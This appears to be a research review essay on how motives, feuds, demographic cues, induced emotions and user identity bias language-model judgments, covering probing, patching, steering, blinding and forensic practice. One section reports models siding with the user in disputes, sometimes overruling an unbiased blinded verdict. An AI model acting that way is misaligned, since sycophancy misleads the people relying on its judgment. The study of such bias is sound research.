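| Accuracy of a probe for whether the requirement applies | Above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Gap in probe accuracy with and without the requirement | At most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Correlation between the probe's reading and the preference for the correct answer | Above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Effect of the patch when the requirement is implied | Above 1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
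| Effect of the patch when the requirement is absent | Within 1 nat | −0.84 | +0.03 |

The patch raised the typical odds of the correct answer from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1 in Qwen3-14B but had no measurable effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that both models encode the requirement but do not use it in the decision.

Several results could have counted against that claim. A probe accuracy of 80% or less would have suggested that the models did not register the requirement, and a correlation above 0.30 would have suggested that they used it. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation was below 0.30 at layer 20, where its probe was most accurate, but peaked just above the threshold, at 0.302, in another layer. The paper's definition of the fault also requires the patch to work, so the patching result for GPT-OSS-20B counts against the claim, yet the paper presents this model as the textbook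 case.

There are other reasons to doubt the GPT-OSS-20B result. Before any patch, the model's average odds were close to even at the point where the experimenters measured its preference, although its written answers were right 77% to 87% of the time. The experimenters may have measured before the model had settled on an answer. They also patched only one layer, and Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge that patching several might work even though patching one did not. Finally, an average effect near zero could hide large shifts that cancel out.

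The result for Qwen3-14B is stronger, but it is less clear what the patch transferred. The final token's activations may contain both the requirement and the answer the model was about to give. If the patch had only copied that answer, it should also have had a large effect on the questions without the requirement, and on average it didn't. The paper mentions a further control, which patches in activations from a different scenario, but reports no results from it.

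The high probe scores also call for some caution, because part of the signal probably comes from the wording that the edit changed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was already 82% accurate at layer 2, which is so early that the model has had little opportunity to work out an unstated requirement.

### How strongly a model represents a motive

A model that accuses the victim's enemy has to infer a motive from the feud and give that motive some weight in deciding who did it. Wu and Shi (2026) studied how a model infers motives in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. Gemma 4 12B, with thinking off, read about Dr Bauer, a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. In most versions, Dr Bauer reports the colleague. The model then rated statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 to 6. Just before each rating, a probe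 measured the same motive in the model's activations.

Wu and Shi used short texts about other events to put the probe and the rating on one scale so they could compare them. A value of 1 matches texts that state the motive outright, and 0 matches texts that state an opposing motive.

| Motive | Reported to the clinic: probe | Reported to the clinic: rating | Reported to the authorities: probe | Reported to the authorities: rating |
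|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings for the two good motives were well above the probe's readings. For the two bad motives, the ratings and readings were both low and did not differ significantly. People who rated the same scenario attributed more of both bad motives to Dr Bauer than Gemma did. Wu and Shi conclude that the model hardly forms a suspicion of malice, rather than hiding one, and that it reports more virtue than its activations contain. Its ratings for intent to harm were slightly below the probe's readings, though, so it may be hiding a little. Using the word "underrepresent" also makes human ratings the standard, and people may be too quick to suspect a whistleblower.

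One of Wu and Shi's checks complicates the conclusion about virtue. When they added a sentence about Dr Bauer competing with the colleague for a position, the rating for self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. The rating must have responded to something the probe missed. If the probe also misses part of what the model represents about duty or concern for others, the gap between activations and ratings is smaller than it looks.

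One sentence giving Dr Bauer a reason for resentment raised the probe's measure of intent to harm by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. The effect was far larger when the model wrote its own explanations. In a similar story about an insurance employee, Gemma named a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues in at most 1% of its completions, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. Adding a grudge raised Gemma's figure to between 55% and 93%. A sentence about the employee moving an armchair left it between 0% and 7%.

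This fits the finding that hostile relationships disturbed judgments in the murder mysteries. A model can attribute very little malice by default and still infer it readily once a story includes a feud. Inferring malice from a grudge is not in itself a mistake, since Wu and Shi asked why someone acted, and a grudge bears directly on that. In a murder case, the error can come next, when the model weighs the motive.

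In the cash-box case, a model could get one of the two steps right and the other wrong. The railway footage doesn't change Brandt's debts, so a probe for the motive should give about the same reading with or without the footage. But the footage should reduce the probability that the model accuses Brandt almost to zero. A model that still accused him might have represented the motive correctly.

Wu and Shi also steered the model by adding the difference between its average activations for texts about malice and texts about duty. At the right strength, this raised ratings for intent to harm to the human level. It also raised ratings for self-interest almost to the human level and increased ratings for concern for others. This activation difference is therefore not specific to malice, so anyone who used it to look for a grudge in a murder story might be measuring something broader.

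### Intention and duty in judgments of blame

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) looked for five factors from psychological theories of blame: whether a person acted deliberately, acted freely, knew or should have known what would happen, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader, unlike the general, knows that workers are cleaning one of them, and orders a strike on it anyway. The models had to rate each person's responsibility and blame from none to high.

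The experimenters used probes to examine the internal activations of five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which reasoned before answering. Deliberate action and duty were the easiest factors to detect. Accuracy approached 90% in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. In most layers of these three models, the probes also beat a classifier that used only the words of the story, so they did not depend on wording alone.

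Yu and colleagues then steered each model along the pattern for each factor. Strengthening the patterns for deliberate action and duty raised responsibility and blame, and weakening them lowered both, in all five models at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. Random patterns, and patterns from probes trained on shuffled labels, did not match these effects. The ability to prevent the harm had the least consistent influence. Of the 50 combinations of model, factor and type of judgment, 33 passed the test at 60% depth, compared with 6 at 20% depth and 9 at the final layer.

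These factors should affect blame, so the small models contain some of the right information and can respond to it. Their verdicts were still poor. Averaged over four prompting methods, Llama-3.1-8B chose the same level of blame as two psychology experts on 33% of questions, while random guessing among the four levels would score 25%. Exact agreement is a strict measure, but information that someone acted deliberately was clearly not enough for the model to determine how much blame that person deserved.

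### An angry judge

A judge's mood is not evidence about the accused, so any effect it has on the verdict is an error. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in Qwen3-4B either by telling it to pretend to feel them or by steering its activations with a pattern derived from emotional and neutral texts. With thinking on, the model gave harsher punishments in short legal cases when anger was induced, as angry people do.

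Models told to feel afraid wrote about what a frightened person would choose, while models steered toward fear wrote as if they were frightened. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to feel afraid. When steered, it became more cautious but still responded to the size of the payoff. The prompted version partly measures how well a model plays a role, since the user has in effect asked for an emotional answer.

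Steering avoids that problem but can damage the model's reasoning. In one example with strong steering, Qwen3-8B wrote that it was shaking, lost track of a simple question about money and kept repeating the instructions. If a model in that state gave a harsher punishment, the cause could be confusion as much as anything resembling anger.

Tak and colleagues also tested whether anger makes a model rely more on stereotypes. They gave Qwen3-4B balanced evidence about a possible violation, plus one cue about the person's social category or role. Neither anger nor sadness reliably made its judgments more consistent with the stereotype. Because the neutral model received the cue too, the comparison measures only whether the emotions changed the cue's influence, not how large that influence was. The researchers suggest that thinking kept the model's reasoning careful in every condition.

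Across their tasks, however, Tak and colleagues found that thinking made models more consistent but also more sensitive to induced emotions. They describe the effect of steering as largely cosmetic on many tasks when models answered without thinking.

### From small models to murder cases

These researchers probed, patched or steered models with between 1 and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5, rated Dr Bauer's motives much as Gemma did. But outside researchers can't inspect the Claude models' activations, and similar ratings could come from different computations. Size may also affect judgments of blame. Among 23 open models that Yu and colleagues tested, the larger ones agreed more closely with the experts.

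The tasks are also very different from the murder mysteries, since none of them includes both a feud and an alibi. The indictments were deliberately ambiguous, so a late change in judgment could not be right or wrong. The car-wash questions have a deciding fact but no suspects. Dr Bauer's case includes a motive, but it doesn't ask who did it.

A direct test would use several versions of a mystery with one possible culprit. The versions would vary whether the victim had a feud with another suspect, and whether the case file states that suspect's alibi or only implies it through a receipt. Probes could show whether the model's activations contain both the feud and the alibi, though a probe could detect the alibi even if the model ignored it. To test how the model uses the alibi, the experimenter could patch activations from the version that states it into the version that implies it. If the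 model then stopped accusing the victim's enemy, but still suspected someone without an alibi after the same patch, it had probably failed to apply an alibi that it was able to use.

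## Instructions to ignore, blinding and separate decision steps

Most people who use commercial models can't probe or patch the models' activations, so they can only change what the model reads. They can ask it to disregard a detail, remove the detail, or have the model collect the relevant facts in one step and decide in another. Asking is the easiest of these but has been the least reliable in experiments so far.

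### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

Christian and Mazor tested such requests on 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, where "yes" is always the good outcome for the person. They adapted the scenarios from a dataset by Tamkin and colleagues. In 91% of that dataset's groups of prompts that should have differed only in race, other wording differed too. For instance, 30-year-old Black, Asian and Hispanic men who wanted to join the military were described as "young", while a white man of the same age was "not young". Christian and Mazor therefore wrote one fixed template per scenario and filled in two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts. Their blinded baseline leaves out race and gender and refers to the person as "they".

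Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 had to answer "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. The table shows the average absolute difference, in logits, between their answers and the blinded baseline.

| What the model was asked to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question, with no special request | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not discriminate by race or gender | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
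| Say what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every request moved the answers further from the baseline. The request that described the goal most exactly, by asking what the model would have decided if it hadn't known, did worst. For GPT-4.1, a distance of 9.24 logits changes the odds by a factor of about 10,000, compared with about 47 with no special request.

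The large change in logits altered many decisions. Models that had to imagine not knowing the person's race and gender became much more likely to say "yes", particularly in scenarios where they would have said "no" if they had not been given that information.

The last row of the table shows whether a redacted version of the case helps. The user asked for a rewrite without race and gender, and the experimenters inserted a correct one as if it were the model's reply. The user then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original. The answers were still much further from the baseline than with no request at all, so a redacted text isn't enough while the full text remains in the conversation. But the instruction to imagine may have caused some of this deviation, since a similar instruction had the worst result of all. Asking for a verdict on the rewrite without mentioning forgetting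 would show how much it contributed.

### How group bias can shrink while the distance grows

The redacted copy did remove the measurable differences between groups. To see how this can happen while the answers drift away from the baseline, take an invented loan application that the model would probably refuse if it were blind:

| Logits in favour of "yes" | Blinded baseline | Group A | Group B | Difference between groups | Average distance from baseline |
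|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special request | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Told to ignore the group | −1.0 | +3.1 | +2.9 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The request raised both groups' answers by about 3 logits. Subtracting one group's answer from the other's cancels this shared shift, but the shift counts in full towards the distance. The model now treats the groups almost equally by approving about 95% of applications that it would have approved 27% of the time when blind.

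In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender and race, it favoured women by 1.95 logits. If the bias in other scenarios reverses in the opposite direction, the average across scenarios can approach zero even though each decision is more biased than before.

A lender probably wouldn't accept this, because a model that approves nearly everyone is no longer assessing applications, though someone who cares only about equal treatment of groups might. The three simpler requests did not achieve equal treatment either. Both models still favoured Black people after each request, and Qwen still favoured women when told to ignore gender or to imagine not knowing it.

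Race and gender can't have influenced the blinded answer, but it could still be wrong for other reasons, and these scenarios have no answer key. The distances show that the models could not do what the requests asked, but not how many mistakes the models made.

### Asking a fresh copy of the model

Christian and Mazor also gave both models a tool for obtaining a blinded answer. The model writes a version of the case without the detail and sends it to a fresh copy of itself. The original model then reads the copy's answer before giving its own.

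The models rarely used the tool unless a request pointed them towards it. With no request about bias, Qwen practically never called a copy and GPT-4.1 did so 3% of the time. Telling them not to discriminate made no difference (1% and 0%). The two other requests worked better, but many of the calls revealed what the model was supposed to hide:

| | Qwen, told to ignore | Qwen, asked to imagine not knowing | GPT-4.1, told to ignore | GPT-4.1, asked to imagine not knowing |
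|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the tool | 30% | 8% | 24% | 35% |
| Calls that named the person's race | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Calls that named the person's gender | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Calls with gendered pronouns | 78% | 65% | 33% | 18% |

Some calls also left out the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation.

To test whether the models would use a good answer if given one, Christian and Mazor skipped this step and supplied the verdict of a correctly blinded copy. They then combined the probabilities. Suppose the copy answers "yes" 70% of the time, and the original model answers "yes" 95% of the time after a "yes" from the copy and 10% of the time after a "no". The final probability of "yes" is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 69.5%, close to the copy's 70%.

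Both models mostly deferred to the copy. Their answers were closer to the blinded baseline than when they were given no special request, and the measurable bias between groups disappeared. This is the best result of any method in the study, but it assumes a perfect redaction. Christian and Mazor could produce one easily because they had templates. A bank with thousands of free-form letters would need a model or a person to do the redacting, and the pronouns show how easily details get missed.

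### When the copy disagrees with the user

Models also tend to side with whoever is asking. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes about matters such as dirty dishes, inheritance and child custody, and gave the models both parties' full accounts. They varied only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side". Switching which party was labelled as the user shifted the preference for a given party by an average of 16.10 logits in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1.

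Instructions were again unreliable. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 logits under every instruction. GPT-4.1's shift fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits under most instructions, but when the user told it not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favoured the other party by 5.94 logits.

For the blinded copy, the experimenters replaced the labels with random letters, such as "Person D's side". The models seldom obtained a blinded verdict themselves, because Qwen almost never called a copy in these disputes and GPT-4.1, which did so in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, often sent too little information. When the experimenters supplied the copy's verdict, GPT-4.1 followed it 79% of the time, overriding 24% of the verdicts that went against the user and 17% of those that supported the user. Qwen overrode 11% and 6%, respectively. (The paper gives Qwen's overall rate of agreement as 85%, which can't be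 right if the rates for the two kinds of verdict are 89% and 94%.) The difference between the two kinds of verdict was statistically significant in most conditions, but not for Qwen when it was told to ignore who the user was, or for GPT-4.1 when it was told not to be sycophantic.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had an unbiased verdict and overruled it. The figures allow a milder interpretation. GPT-4.1 also overruled 17% of the verdicts that favoured the user, so most of its overruling can't have been an attempt to please. The extra 7 points could arise if the model combined the copy's verdict with its own leaning, much as the models in the car-wash tests combined the distance with the purpose of the trip.

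Whatever their cause, the overrides leave a record, since anyone can read what the model sent to the copy and what came back. Written reasoning, by contrast, may omit the real influence. A developer could prevent these overrides by returning the copy's verdict directly, but then the model that knows the user couldn't correct a verdict when the redaction had removed something essential.

### A reminder to be critical

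The reminders that Zheng and colleagues tested are closer to what ordinary users write. For the workplace choices, they added the sentence "When using external information, evaluate it critically", either at the start of the user's question or in the system or developer message, which ranks above the user's. They tested this only on the five open-weight models. On average, the added sentence reduced the effect of bad accounts from 14.1 points to 8.9 (about 37%), but this reduction was just short of the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.067). The effect of good accounts rose slightly, from 21.5 to 22.9 points.

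A 37% reduction can overstate how much the reminder protects a model's judgment, as Qwen3-30B-A3B shows. The reminder cut that model's response to bad accounts from 31.4 points to 19.1, but it barely changed what the model chose after reading one. The model then took the less cautious action 16.9% of the time without the reminder and 16.4% with it. The gap narrowed because the rate with no account fell from 48.2% to 35.4%, closer to the rate after a bad account.

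Zheng and colleagues call this risk "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness". The averages for all five models follow the same pattern:

| Less cautious choices | No passage | After bad account | After good account | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 42.7% | 28.6% | 64.2% | 35.6 points |
| With the reminder | 34.2% | 25.4% | 57.1% | 31.7 points |

The reminder made the models more cautious in every column. Measuring from the original baseline of 42.7% reverses the conclusion about the reminder. With the reminder, bad accounts leave the models 17.3 points below that baseline instead of 14.1, so their effect grows, while the effect of good accounts shrinks from 21.5 points to 14.4. Both baselines are valid. The matched baseline isolates the effect of the passage when the reminder is present, while the original baseline shows the combined effect of the passage and the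 reminder.

The last column compares the two kinds of account directly, so it does not depend on the choice of baseline. On that measure, the reminder reduced the models' sensitivity by about 11%. The reduction was about 19% when the reminder was in the user's question and only 3% when it was in the higher-ranking message.

The reminder for the Reddit opinions, "Please remain objective when answering this question", did slightly better on the same kind of measure. The gap between opposing opinions fell from 55.5 to 46.5 points for housing, from 39.9 to 32.1 for energy and from 27.8 to 23.7 for work. A shift in the baseline can't explain these reductions of 15% to 20%.

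None of this shows whether the reminders improved decisions, because neither set of tasks has correct answers. The charger task does have a right answer, so it could show whether they help. A useful reminder should make models choose the right charger more often after reading reviews, and no less often when there are no reviews. Zheng and colleagues did not try the reminders on that task.

Telling a model to disregard motives in criminal cases would carry the same risk. The model might just become more reluctant to accuse people. Brandt's debts would then appear to matter less, but the model would also start to miss culprits whom other evidence identifies.

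### Extracting the facts before deciding

Because reminders left most of the influence in place, Zheng and colleagues suggest separating the search for information from the decision. In the first call, the model would read everything, extract the facts that bear on the user's criteria and record each fact's source. In the second, a fresh conversation, it would decide using only the criteria, those facts and their sources. For the charger, the model would then receive the prices, the specifications and the shopper's rule, but no reviews.

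Christian and Mazor's attempt at redaction within one conversation failed, which suggests that the fresh conversation matters. Keeping the sources also matters, because the deciding call may need to treat verified footage differently from a neighbour's recollection, and a person can check the extracts against the originals. Scoring murder suspects factor by factor also split up the judgment, but each scoring question still included the whole story.

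Nobody has tested this design on these tasks, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the extraction could omit or distort relevant facts. The extracting call also reads the reviews and the feuds, so they could influence what it selects. If a feud biases the model against the victim's enemy, it might extract every fact that suggests the enemy's guilt and leave out a receipt from another town. The deciding call would then receive a well-sourced but one-sided file, with no way to detect the omission.

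Extraction is also difficult because a fact's relevance can depend on other facts. Suppose the cash-box file includes a commuter's complaint that the station clock runs two hours slow. The complaint looks like clutter that an extractor should remove, but it undermines the alibi when read alongside footage timed by that clock. A good test would therefore plant some such facts and measure how many of them, and how much of the background, reach the deciding call.

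### What forensic examiners don't get to see

Forensic laboratories have faced a similar problem with human experts. A fingerprint examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed may see a better match. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a former US advisory body, held that examiners "should rely solely on task-relevant information". In England and Wales, a statutory code of practice, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), governs forensic work. Digital Forensics Magazine (2026) reports that the code's safeguards for interpretation include controls on cognitive bias.

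*More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015), a post on the blog Forensic Science, Statistics and the Law, considers the objection that potentially biasing information could also make an examiner's conclusion more accurate. A confession, for example, is good evidence of guilt. Similarly, statisticians sometimes accept a biased estimator because its estimates are usually closer to the true value.

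In response, the post argues that the examiner should report how strong the physical evidence is and leave the more accurate conclusion to the judge or jury, who should combine the report with everything else. If the examiner has already mixed in the confession, the judge or jury can't tell how much of the report is based on the physical evidence.

In the cash-box case without the footage, suppose a smudged fingerprint on the shelf is ten times as likely if Brandt took the box as if Brandt did not. Starting from odds of 1/3, the debts (a ratio of 3) and the print (a ratio of 10) give odds of 1/3 × 3 × 10 = 10, or a probability of 91%. If the examiner knows about the debts and lets them inflate the print's ratio from 10 to 30, a jury that also hears about the debts counts them twice and arrives at odds of 30, or 97%.

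Mixing also makes it hard to tell whether a technique works. The post cites a study that compared microscopic hair examinations with DNA results. The examinations appeared to have some value, but the examiners had not been blinded to other information about the cases, which may partly explain their success. Similarly, a model that names the right culprit in a file full of motives may have reasoned well about the alibis or may just have picked the most likely enemy.

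Laboratories can also control when examiners see information. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, point out that people can reach different decisions when they see the same information in a different order. Their procedure ranks information by how objective, relevant and potentially biasing it is, and uses the ranking to decide what the examiner sees first. The examiner can then record a first judgment before seeing potentially biasing material.

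### Deciding beforehand what is irrelevant

The forensic rule works because the jury still hears about the debts that are withheld from the examiner. When a model makes the final decision itself, nobody later in the process can consider the details that were removed.

Removing race from a loan application is usually acceptable, because the lender can decide in advance that race should not count. Christian and Mazor note, however, that knowing certain facts can sometimes make even these decisions fairer. It is harder to decide in advance whether a motive should count. Whoever prepares the cash-box file has to assess the footage before knowing whether to remove Brandt's debts, and that assessment is already much of the judging.

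How much harm a wrong guess does depends on the rest of the file. If the file includes the footage, removing the debts makes no practical difference. If it doesn't, an investigator deciding whom to interview first would see four equally likely suspects, when the full file makes Brandt three times as likely as any of the others. Always deleting motives therefore discards useful evidence in open cases, though it does no harm in settled ones.

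Considering the evidence in sequence, an idea from forensics, would reduce this drawback. The model would first judge the file without the motive and stop there if the motive could not plausibly change the outcome. Suppose an accusation requires a probability of at least 90%, or odds of 9. With the footage in the file, Brandt's odds without the debts are 1/300, so the debts would need a likelihood ratio of at least 2,700 to justify an accusation, far more than any ordinary debt would provide. If the motive could still change the outcome, the model would add it in a later step, and the record would include how far the answer moved.

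This would still require someone to judge how large the ratio for a motive could plausibly be. A model might also stick to its first answer, as most did in the cyberattack cases, or give the motive too much weight because it came last. A reader who doesn't know about the debts also has less reason to check whether Brandt staged the alibi.

The forensic debate has not resolved the hardest case, in which information is relevant to an examiner's task but adds very little to the analysis and carries a serious risk of distorting it. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* describes this case and suggests that examiners perhaps should not see such information, but the National Commission expressed no view. For a model judging a murder, a suspect's feud with the victim may often be information of this kind.
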